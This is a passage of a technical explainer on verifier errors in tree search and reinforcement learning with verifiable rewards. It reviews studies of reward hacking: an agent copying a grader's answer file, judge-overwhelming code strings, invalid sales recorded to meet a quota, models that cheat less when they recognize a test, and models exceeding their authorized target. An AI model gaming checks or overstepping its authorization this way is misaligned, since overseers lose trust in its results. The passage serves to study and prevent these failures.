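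Another approach is to recheck the winner with a stricter method than the search used. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search that uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, followed by a check in exact fractions. The check replaces each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the direction that keeps the result valid. The search can still exploit rounding errors, but a result that depends on them will fail the final check.

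### Remedies for unreliable step scores

**Voting at the end.** *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using a 7-billion-parameter PRM with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator. The averages below cover two mathematics benchmarks and one each for science, common sense and logic. The last column gives the estimated total computation per MATH problem, in trillions of operations.

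| Method | Average accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 47.9% | 2 |
| Majority vote among 25 samples | 56.2% | 45 |
| The same, with votes weighted by the PRM | 59.4% | 253 |
| Beam search with step scores | 46.0% | 339 |
| The same, with a vote among the final answers | 57.0% | 340 |
| Beam search with predicted-success scores and a vote | 60.7% | 217 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency | 63.1% | 290 |

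Beam search with step scores did worse than a single sample, despite using about 160 times as much computation, because it lost accuracy on problems unlike the verifier's training data. Accuracy on MATH rose from 70.6% to 77.4%, but accuracy on science questions fell from 56.0% to 44.8%. When the same search returned the most common of its five final answers instead of the highest-scoring one, accuracy on the science questions rose to 62.1%. Correct answers had often remained among the final candidates but were not selected.

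Majority voting without a verifier came within a point of this improved beam search using about an eighth of the compute. A search method should therefore have to beat both majority voting and best-of-n.

**Less strict selection.** The new method of Fadeeva and colleagues builds five solutions separately and chooses the final answer by vote. At each step, the generator proposes a continuation, and the system accepts it with a probability that rises with two scores, one for the step's correctness and one for the predicted success of the whole path. After five rejections, the system picks one of the rejected proposals at random, favouring those with higher scores. A step with a slightly lower score can therefore be chosen, and one overrated step can't spread to all five solutions.

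The new method beats the best beam search by 2.4 points. With only the correctness score, it averaged 61.8%, compared with 57.0% for beam search and voting with the same score. Random acceptance and separate solutions therefore seem to help most when the score is weak. The method needs a setting for how strongly to trust the scores, and the figures above use the best of the four tried.

Yu, Li and Wang also tried selecting candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. In their most random setting, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 11% more likely to be picked than one with a score of 0. This setting still kept a valid path more often than the verifier's strict ranking did, by 6 points on MATH and 11 points on unfamiliar problems. This is probably because the highest-scoring candidates often resemble each other, so they tend to be wrong together.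 The test covered individual rounds of selection and did not establish whether complete searches would give more correct answers.

*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that can reconsider earlier steps without the tree growing exponentially. The method keeps at most a fixed number of partial answers at each depth and extends one at a time, choosing by average score plus a bonus for rarely visited ones. Once a depth is full, the search can't return to earlier depths. To make room, it can delete all partial answers that share an opening with a solution it has just completed. It can also stop early when enough completed solutions agree.

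With Qwen3-14B as both generator and verifier, the new method averaged 45.7% on four benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic, compared with 40.7% for beam search and 41.2% for MCTS. It generated about 30,000 tokens per problem, compared with 48,000 for beam search and 115,000 for MCTS. On a set of competition problems from 2024, ten of its 60 successes came only after it had completed a wrong solution.

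Backtracking alone explains little of the gain in accuracy. Without deletion and early stopping, the method averaged 41.7%, one point above beam search, though it used less than half the tokens. Adding deletion raised the average to 44.9%, which suggests that trying different openings matters more than returning to old ones. Backtracking also depends on a bad path eventually getting low scores, which won't happen if the verifier overrates the same form at every step.

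**A better verifier.** Xu and colleagues also ran their comparison with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator and two verifiers. Replacing Llama's judgement of its own work with a specialized PRM raised beam search from 42.5% to 56.9%, and their own method from 45.1% to 62.4%. Their method beat beam search by only 2.6 points with Llama as the verifier and 5.5 points with the PRM. Like the perplexity experiment, this suggests improving the scores before refining the search.

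### A procedure for setting the width

1. Set the total budget, including the cost of running the verifier, and measure majority voting and best-of-n at that budget. Tree search is worth considering only if it can beat both.

2. On labelled questions from the intended use, compare width 2 with width 1, as Dalal and colleagues recommend. If there is no clear gain, improve or replace the verifier before trying anything wider.

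3. If width 2 helps, test widths 4 and 8 with a fixed number of continuations per survivor. Separately, vary the number of continuations at a fixed width. Yu, Li and Wang found that writing more candidates without keeping more could make results worse. Record both coverage and final accuracy, and compare the highest-scoring answer with a vote among the survivors.

4. Split the results by difficulty and subject. Snell and colleagues nearly matched best-of-64 with only 16 solutions by choosing the search method for each difficulty level. That figure leaves out the cost of estimating difficulty, for which they drew 2,048 samples per question.

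5. Test some of the cuts directly. Complete every candidate several times, check the answers, and see how often the verifier keeps a viable path. Then compare that rate with a random choice of the same size. With 64 candidates and 16 completions each, one cut takes 1,024 completions, so it makes sense to begin with the first cut and fewer completions. A verifier that does no better than chance should not prune anything, although its scores for complete answers may still be useful.

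6. Compare the steps that the search keeps with those it drops, looking at length, repetition and stock phrases. If a feature becomes more common with each cut but does not go with correct answers, the verifier is at fault, and changing the width is unlikely to solve the problem.

7. Choose among the tested widths by the rules given above for n: take the smallest that is within the margin of error of the best, and confirm it on new questions.

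8. In use, record the gap between the lowest score kept and the highest score dropped. Dalal and colleagues looked at a similar gap, between the two highest scores, in perplexity-guided searches on biology questions. It was below 0.1 in 44% of selections, which they interpret as nearly random choice. A small gap can also mean that two candidates are almost identical, so it helps to find out how much the score changes when someone merely rewords a step. If most gaps are smaller than that change, the wording may be deciding which paths survive.

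## Long chain-of-thought: how training writes a verifier's errors into the model

When a verifier overrates a line of reasoning during RLVR, the mistake changes the model's weights, so it can affect answers to questions that the verifier never scored. The same mistake during a tree search affects only the answer that search produces.

### One update with eight responses

Suppose RLVR uses the crude checker from the fraction problem, which accepts any response that contains the number 14. One update has four stages:

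1. **Sample.** The model writes eight responses. Three correctly reach x = 14. The other five expand the bracket wrongly and reach x = 7. Four of these stop there, while the fifth also works out the denominator, 14, before giving 7 as its answer.

2. **Check.** The checker gives a reward of 1 to the three correct responses and to the wrong one that mentions 14. The other four get 0.

3. **Compare.** The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. That comes to +1 for each accepted response and −1 for each rejected one.

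4. **Change the weights.** For each response, the training program computes the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the response's log-probability. It multiplies each direction by the advantage, averages the eight results and moves the weights a small step that way.

The accepted error has the same advantage as the correct responses, so the update reinforces it exactly as it reinforces them.

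Of the five responses with the wrong expansion, four lower its probability and one raises it, so the update makes this error less likely overall. But once a response contains the error, the update favours working out the denominator over stopping at 7. Over repeated updates, such errors should become rarer, but a growing share of the responses that still contain them should include the line that gets them accepted. When all eight responses pass, every advantage is zero, so the question no longer changes the model, even if some of the responses are wrong.

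### Why the habit outlasts the verifier

Repairing a best-of-n verifier removes the fault from the next answer, but repairing or switching off an RLVR verifier does not remove the habits it has already trained into the model.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, observed this in a four-billion-parameter model that explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. A good explanation cites only the features of the request that forced the decision. A program can identify these features exactly, so the researchers could train the model on a flawed score while recording the true one. One flawed score rewarded explanations for citing enough features to force the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones.

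Over 150 updates, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. On new cases, the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 and 0.639. When tested on 80 cases from real policies of a kind it had never seen, a model trained this way still cited nearly every feature, even though the test did not use the flawed score.

### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

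Moya and colleagues work out when such a habit grows. They divide responses into correct ones, which have probability g, accepted errors, which have probability h, and rejected ones. The verifier accepts a response with probability s = g + h, and the share of accepted responses that are wrong is w = h/s.

They model training as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously in the direction that raises s fastest. Let G, H and N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Each one points in the direction that increases its group's log-probability fastest. The balance between accepted errors and correct responses then changes at the rate

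d/dt log(h/g) = s(1 − s) [(H − G)·(G − N) + w|H − G|²]

The wrong share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. Moya and colleagues name its two terms:

- **Correctness-to-hack leakage**, (H − G)·(G − N), is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct ones. In the fraction problem, suppose that correct responses often work out the denominator and rejected ones never do. Learning to work it out separates correct from rejected responses, but the accepted errors contain that line every time, so they gain even more.
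- **Hack bias**, w|H − G|², arises because accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share. It is never negative, and it grows with w if the gradients stay the same, so accepted errors can feed their own growth. Negative leakage can outweigh it.

In the simplest case, there is one response of each kind, and training can adjust each response's score separately. The rate is then (1 − s)(h − g), so accepted errors gain on correct responses only if they are already more common. But in a neural network, responses share weights, and errors that start as a minority can still take over.

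A growing wrong share doesn't always mean that the model is getting worse. Correctness is g = s(1 − w), so

dg/dt = (1 − w) ds/dt − s dw/dt

Reward rises while correctness falls when the second term is larger than the first and acceptance is still growing. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 70% and the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 20% to 25%, correctness improves from 48% to 52.5%. If the wrong share instead rises to 40%, correctness drops to 42%, although the reward rises by the same amount. In simulations that started with two-thirds of responses accepted, correctness fell from the start when half of the accepted responses were wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and rose throughout when 10% were wrong.

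The analysis assumes a fixed verifier, a fixed set of questions, gradients without sampling noise, and no false rejections. Real verifiers do reject some correct answers, which can lower the model's correctness even while accepted errors become rarer. The growth condition also applies only to the model's current state, so it gives the direction of change at that moment, not the final result.

### What the training record leaves out

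Using the formula requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong, and the training record does not contain that information. The responses a verifier accepts might all be correct, or some might be wrong. With the same verifier, training samples the same responses, gives the same rewards and makes the same updates in either case, because the calculation does not use correctness. Any alarm computed from the record will therefore go off equally often whether or not some accepted responses are wrong.

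Moya and colleagues prove two further limits. Even if errors certainly exist, no method that uses only the record is guaranteed to identify them. And no adjustment to training based on the record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without losing correct responses. This includes penalties on how far training may move the model, which depend only on the model and the verifier.

These results concern guarantees for methods with no knowledge of the task. But the record includes the responses, so anyone who can do fractions can see that 7/14 isn't 2/5. In practice, more detailed logs of rewards and gradients can't replace a separate source of information about correctness.

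### Correcting the update with audits

One such source is an audit, in which someone checks a sample of accepted responses. The training program then estimates the direction in which accepted errors become more likely and moves the weights away from it. Moya and colleagues first use a projection to remove any part of this correction that would change how fast acceptance grows, so any reduction in accepted errors becomes an equal gain in correct responses.

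They tested this on a model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last pair, so copying the hint earned full reward. Each run lasted 20 rounds and used 320 responses.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
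| Before RLVR | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| RLVR without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Every accepted response audited, with projection | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Every accepted response audited, no projection | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| A quarter audited, with projection | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| A quarter audited, no projection | 99.5% | 96.1% |

With projection, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 labels per run. Projection raised correctness sooner (85.0% after five rounds, versus 65.6% without it) but did not improve the final result, so most of the benefit came from the labels. If every accepted response is audited, subtracting the error direction with a weight of 1 is equivalent to giving accepted errors no reward, which is simpler to implement.

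The experiment also favoured audits. Earlier fine-tuning had taught the model to copy the hint, so more than half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start and even a few audits would find examples. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 responses would rarely appear in 72 labels, so audits would probably start to correct it only after it had spread.

### Which verifier errors do the most damage

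Wrong acceptances are usually more dangerous than wrong rejections. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on long sums with decimals and added errors to an exact checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format did the same, because the model learned to avoid that format.

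When the checker accepted any response containing a chosen word, the effect on accuracy depended on the word. With "Certainly", the models usually opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Accuracy levelled off below its normal peak. With "python", they wrote code-like text with an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. For example, a checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low led to a plateau. Accepting errors on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the final result was worse. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended more on how often the model already used a trigger phrase and whether responses containing it were more or less accurate than others. Phrases that went with wrong answers caused collapse if they were common and tended to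 disappear if they were rare.

### Rubrics and model judges

Medical advice and other open-ended tasks have no single answer to check, so developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a language model judge which criteria a response meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models served as a reference.

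Every 25 training iterations, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, and weighted each criterion by its importance in the rubric.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
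| Weak | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge on medical questions, models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the smaller one. Their wrong share started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The share could have risen even if the models weren't learning to exploit the judge, because wrong credits arriving at a constant rate make up more of the new ones as a model runs out of real improvements. But the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. The medical model's performance on HealthBench, a separate test, also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, it was still improving at the last checkpoint.

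The judges made three main kinds of mistake: they marked a multi-part criterion as met when the response met only some of its parts, inferred claims that the response never stated, or accepted a response that only loosely matched the criterion's topic. The proportions of each kind barely changed during training and were similar for both judges, though the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. An audit before training could therefore have identified these kinds of mistake but not how common they would become.

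Training can also produce outputs that an ordinary audit would not include. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI agents that use email, calendars and other apps on a simulated phone. The test's verifier compares an agent's actions with a reference, using exact checks for items such as message IDs and a language-model judge for free text. In search tasks, the only action to check was the agent's final message, so the reward depended heavily on the judge.

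When the researchers used this verifier for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its final message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. The messages contained no useful answer, but they overwhelmed the judge, which accepted them. In later experiments, a general check of the message's style stopped this exploit.

Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled runs by various models attempting the benchmark's tasks. 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. The test set probably contained no code-like strings, because the agent produced them only under training pressure.

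### Would an exact check solve the problem?

Poor verifiers may not explain all these failures, and training with an exact verifier isn't necessarily safe. An exact verifier accepts no errors under the standard it applies, but the reward may still combine exact measurements badly, and training may still fail to teach the skill.

Both happened in *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). A four-billion-parameter model had to find the smallest set of facts that forced a policy's decision. It could make up to 30 queries, each returning either the policy's decision on an altered request or whether a set of facts was sufficient. An exact program scored the final answer.

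The first reward was the sum of several exact measurements. When three facts formed the only minimal answer, the reward was 1.00 for giving exactly those three, 0.74 for adding two irrelevant facts, and 0.47 for giving only two of the three, ignoring the small penalty for queries about altered requests. A model that is unsure about a fact therefore does better by including it. Within 25 training steps, the share of exactly minimal answers fell from 58% to 33%, while the average reward rose slightly.

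A corrected reward function gave much more weight to exact answers and penalized each extra fact, which lowered the padded answer's score from 0.74 to 0.34. This removed the incentive to pad, but accuracy on 64 held-out cases only rose from 53% to 56%, a difference well within chance. The model's method changed more than its results did. It stopped using queries on altered requests and used all 30 to check whether sets of facts were sufficient. In a second run with the same reward function, accuracy fell to 6%. The reward fell too, so this was a failure of training and not an exploit.

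These were short runs on one small model, and training on an exact score can work. In the same group's study of flawed scores, it raised the true score on new cases from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and to 0.905 in another.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a related problem in rubrics. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% concerned accuracy or things to avoid. After medical training with the strong judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also much longer and less accurate. Judging each criterion perfectly would not fix this, because the rubric hardly penalizes length or inaccuracy.

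### What to log and audit during training

**Testing a verifier on deliberately bad responses before training can show what kind of failure to expect.** Arunkumar and colleagues created explanations that were padded, incomplete or wrong, and measured how often each flawed score preferred the worse of two explanations. The score that ignored padding preferred the worse one in 21% of pairs. This measure, together with whether a score tended to be too generous or too strict, predicted the kind of failure that followed but not its size. The same flaw lowered the true score by 0.22 points in the main experiment but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in repeat runs with different software and settings. At the same rate of wrong preferences, generous scores did more harm than strict ones.

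Developers should log correctness alongside reward by testing the model at regular checkpoints on a fixed set of questions that training doesn't use. People or a stricter check should label the answers. Training reward alone doesn't show when correctness starts to fall. In the rubric study, the weak judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked.

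**Auditing a random sample of accepted responses gives an estimate of the share that are wrong.** With 100 labels per checkpoint, a rise in that share from 10% to 20% is barely distinguishable from chance. Auditors can usefully sample more heavily from problems the model has recently started to pass, because new exploits should appear there first. They then have to weight each label by the inverse of the response's chance of selection. If they check half of the newly accepted responses and a twentieth of the others, each label counts as 2 responses in the first group and 20 in the second.

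Counting the groups in which every response gets the same reward can help detect a weak verifier. These groups contribute nothing to the update. If their number rises because most responses pass, either the questions have become too easy or the model has learned to exploit the verifier. In one run by Arunkumar and colleagues, the verifier checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Nearly every response passed, and 137 of 150 updates had no effect.

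**Tracking features that the verifier ignores can reveal exploits.** Useful features include length, language, repeated phrases, code-like text and the number of items cited. It is necessary to track several because an exploit may show up in only one. In the padding runs, the number of features cited in the explanations left the normal range within the first third of training, while their length looked normal.

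When training uses a rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues measure how far the model has absorbed the criteria. The model answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they calculate how much less probable the same answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap normally shrinks as training succeeds. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The method needs no outside judge, but it can't reveal faults in the rubric itself.

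**When using a true verifier at every training step is impractical, using it at some steps may be enough.** In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using it in one step out of ten largely prevented plateaus, but preventing collapse took one step in two. The models usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

**Saved checkpoints, responses and verifier versions** help developers recover from an exploit. When an audit finds one, they can rescore the saved responses with the repaired verifier to find when the exploit began to earn reward. They can then restart training from a checkpoint before that point. Continuing from the latest model is riskier, because the repaired verifier discourages the old habit only when the habit lowers the reward.

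## Long chain-of-thought: testing whether more thinking produces more shortcuts

A reasoning model in ordinary use usually has no outside verifier, but it still selects among answers within its chain of thought. It writes a possible answer, checks it, and keeps or revises it. It learned its standard for a good answer in training, partly from what the training verifier accepted. More thinking means more candidates and more checks against that standard. The extra checks should remove bad answers if the standard matches the task, but if the model has learned a flawed verifier's errors, they could lead to more shortcuts, meaning answers that pass a check without doing what the task asks.

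In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) set out two opposite predictions. Longer reasoning gives the model a chance to drop shortcuts if they are quick, habitual responses, but it should produce more of them if the model finds them by reasoning. A simple count of shortcuts can mislead, because a model that reasons longer also solves more tasks properly and has fewer left to cheat on.

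### Rules and lists of labels

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that cleanly separates genuine solutions from shortcuts. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, labels every train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that explains the labels. For example, train0 might have a red car and go east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A genuine solution is the rule "a train is eastbound if it has a red car", whereas a shortcut just lists the labels: "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound".

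The usual check applies the submitted rule to the given trains and compares the resulting labels with the true ones. It can't compare the rule's text with a reference, because there are many ways to write the same rule. Since the check only compares labels, both the list and the rule pass.

The renaming test applies the same submission to a copy of the problem in which every train and car has a new name but keeps its colour and other properties. The red-car rule still gives the right labels, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. Helff and colleagues count an output as a shortcut if it passes on the original problem and fails on the renamed one. The test requires only the final output, so it works on models whose reasoning is hidden. It also catches disguised lists, such as one GPT-5 rule that classed a train as eastbound if it contained any of several cars identified by name.

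Renaming does not catch every shortcut. A rule could describe each eastbound train separately by its colours and loads, pass the renaming test, and still be useless for classifying new trains. Catching this shortcut would require testing it on new trains labelled by the rule that generated the problem.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 problems, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (though the high-effort counts by tier add up to 83). The table shows the hardest tier. Its last column, calculated from their figures, gives the percentage of problems without a genuine rule on which the model submitted a shortcut.

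| Effort | Average tokens per problem, all tiers | Genuine rules | Shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of problems without a genuine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,200 | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 4,900 | 23% | 18 | 9% |
| High | 13,100 | 44% | 59 | 42% |

More thinking made the model much better at the task but also much more likely to submit a shortcut when it failed. At high effort, about a third of the answers that passed the ordinary check in this tier were shortcuts. Reducing the effort to low would remove the shortcuts but also most of the genuine rules. Adding the renaming test to the verifier would reject the shortcuts and keep the genuine rules.

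This is good evidence about one model on one kind of problem, with a single answer per problem at each effort level. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not extend to mathematics or other kinds of reasoning. They also report more shortcuts on harder problems, with 458 in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the easier half. However, GPT-5-nano produced 368 of these, so the totals mostly reflect the behavior of one small model.

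### More thinking on other tasks

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested a wider range of situations. In one of their eight settings, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, one of the instruction files is empty, and the model can either report the problem or make up an answer. In a third, the model is asked to write a program that passes a set of unit tests, one of which expects the wrong output.

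They compared low and high reasoning effort for six models. Some models had budgets of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens, and the others used the developer's own low and high settings. All six took more shortcuts on average at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three. If effort made no difference, all six would show an increase one time in 64, or somewhat more often because the models faced the same tasks.

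But each model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced shortcuts. With more reasoning effort, the two Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. Averaged over all settings, the Claude models took shortcuts at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. This suggests that some shortcuts are default behavior that a little reasoning corrects, while others take reasoning to find. The average effect of reasoning effort is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a particular task.

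*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested thirteen models on longer tasks. The models used a command line, Python and files to build data pipelines, investigate logs, speed up programs and reconstruct datasets. Each kind of task had six steps. In one step, the model had to find certain request IDs in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. In one run, o3 found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them in two calls.

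The benchmark scores correctness and honesty separately, so the o3 run counted as both correct and an exploit. A program outside the model's workspace recomputes the right answers, and fixed rules flag possible exploits in the record of commands and files. A manual review found real exploits in 47 of 50 flagged runs and in none of 50 unflagged runs.

Thaman also joined steps into chains of up to seven. The exploit rate was low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step depending on something only the grader has, such as hidden data, whereas models can check their own work in the first four. A model that can't check whether honest work will pass may have more to gain from an exploit.

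The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the jump is weak. Each model attempted five chains of each length, or 65 across all models, so a rate of 8.1% is about five chains. Longer chains also offer more opportunities for an exploit, and a constant 1.7% chance at each step would give about 8.1% over five steps. Chain length also differs from thinking time, because a longer chain gives the model more work, not more time to think about the same work.

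### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

Helff and colleagues argue that shortcuts on the train problems are specific to models trained with RLVR. The models they list as trained without it, including GPT-4o and the Ministral family, produced no shortcuts. But these models also differ from the RLVR-trained models in other ways. GPT-4o found a genuine rule for only 2% of problems in the third tier and 1% in the fourth. Only about half of the Ministral models' outputs had valid syntax, and an invalid output can't pass either check. Helff and colleagues also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

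Differences in ability don't fully explain the differences in shortcuts. The chat version of GPT-5, which is presumed to have had no RLVR training, solved more of the two hardest tiers than GPT-5-nano, but it produced no shortcuts there and GPT-5-nano produced 331. But two Olmo 3 models with documented RLVR training also produced none. Olmo 3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer, produced 13.

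The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each. One copy earned reward from the ordinary check of the labels and the other from the renamed problems. Everything else was the same, and the maximum reward was 10.

With the ordinary check, the model's scores on the original and renamed problems rose together until about step 250. The score on the original problems then kept rising while the score on the renamed ones levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. When the reward came from the renamed problems, the gap stayed near zero. This is direct evidence that a flawed check can teach shortcuts and that a better check can prevent them. However, the experiment covered only one run per check and did not test the effect of thinking time. It also does not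 establish that OpenAI trained GPT-5-mini on a check with this flaw.

Results from other pairs of models point the same way but are less clear. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found relative increases of 32% to 170% in the rate of shortcuts. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat.

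In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and pretraining, had 13.9%. But R1-Zero lacked the supervised fine-tuning that DeepSeek-V3 had, which could explain part of the difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits on the standard tasks, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had exploit rates below 1%. Thaman notes that all four had some reinforcement learning as part of broader training. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't make frequent exploits inevitable. The evidence best fits the narrower claim that training against a check that accepts shortcuts makes them more likely, while better checks or other parts of training can keep them rare.

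Low exploit rates on standard tasks may not hold on harder ones. Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the opportunities for exploits, raising the median length of an honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. The exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but the rate rose for all thirteen models. Exact comparisons of small rates call for caution because some are hard to reconcile with the sample. Each model attempted ten instances of each kind of work. Even if every instance included all six steps, a single exploit would exceed 1% of the total, yet some published rates are as low as 0.3%.

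### Wrong methods and distraction

In the train problems, a shortcut gives an answer that isn't a real rule. In science and mathematics, a model can reach the right answer without a sound argument for it, which Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call solution hacking in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. In one of their chemistry examples, a model had to identify a thallium salt from its metal content of 81%. It recalled thallium sulfate, which was the right answer, and confirmed that the figure matched, but stopped without ruling out other salts.

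Their definition also covers sound answers that avoid the skill a problem was meant to test. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the size of the primes, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack, although the matching product proves the answer correct, because every whole number has only one prime factorization. The shortcut matters to someone measuring number-theoretic insight but not to a user who needs the primes.

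A panel of language-model judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to olympiad-style problems and 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. On the two harder sets, the panel also flagged many answers credited as correct. GPT-4.1 had the highest share, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%.

The panel flagged 61% of the solutions that experts considered hacks and 17% of those they considered sound. Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds, but a panel with these error rates would overstate any true rate below about 30%. If 10% of solutions were hacks, it would flag 21%. The panel flagged almost nothing on easy problems, so false alarms must be rarer there, and part of the rise in flagged solutions with difficulty could come from the judges' errors.

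These results don't show that more thinking leads to worse methods, because Ren and colleagues did not vary thinking time. They also only conjecture that RLVR is responsible. GPT-4.1, which had the highest rate, doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering. Models may simply guess when a problem is too hard for them.

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy without any shortcut. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked older models how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. The question added that, according to a riddle, there was a 61% probability that these were a Red Delicious and a navel orange. The answer is 2, but Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as they reasoned longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant probability in the calculation. This is distraction rather than verifier hacking,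 since no check would accept the wrong answer. The two can be distinguished by testing, because distraction lowers the pass rate on any sound check, while an answer that relies on a shortcut fails only the checks that the shortcut doesn't exploit.

### Rates for recent models

Developers could provide much better evidence by publishing cheating rates at several effort levels. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 already does something similar for ability, showing performance as a curve across reasoning effort, but the recent figures for misbehaviour are single rates. OpenAI reports that on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, which fell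 to 20.0% with an instruction against hacking. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in a test does not establish reliability in other settings. One reason is that recent models may recognize a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured cheating on tasks designed to tempt a model. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment, however, adding a line that described it as a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These are quick, tentative results, and Fable 5.2 still exploited a flawed task from an ordinary coding benchmark.

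Anthropic's audits of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 point to a similar problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model linked signs of test awareness to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts. Anthropic did not report how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Longer thinking might also give a model more chance to recognize a test, which could hide an increase in shortcuts.

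### A procedure for testing the thinking budget

1. **Choose tasks of varied difficulty**, including some that the model can't solve at any budget. Tell the model what to do when it can't find a solution, since otherwise a made-up answer may reflect an unclear instruction. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip unsolvable tasks, made-up answers in the setting with the empty file fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%.

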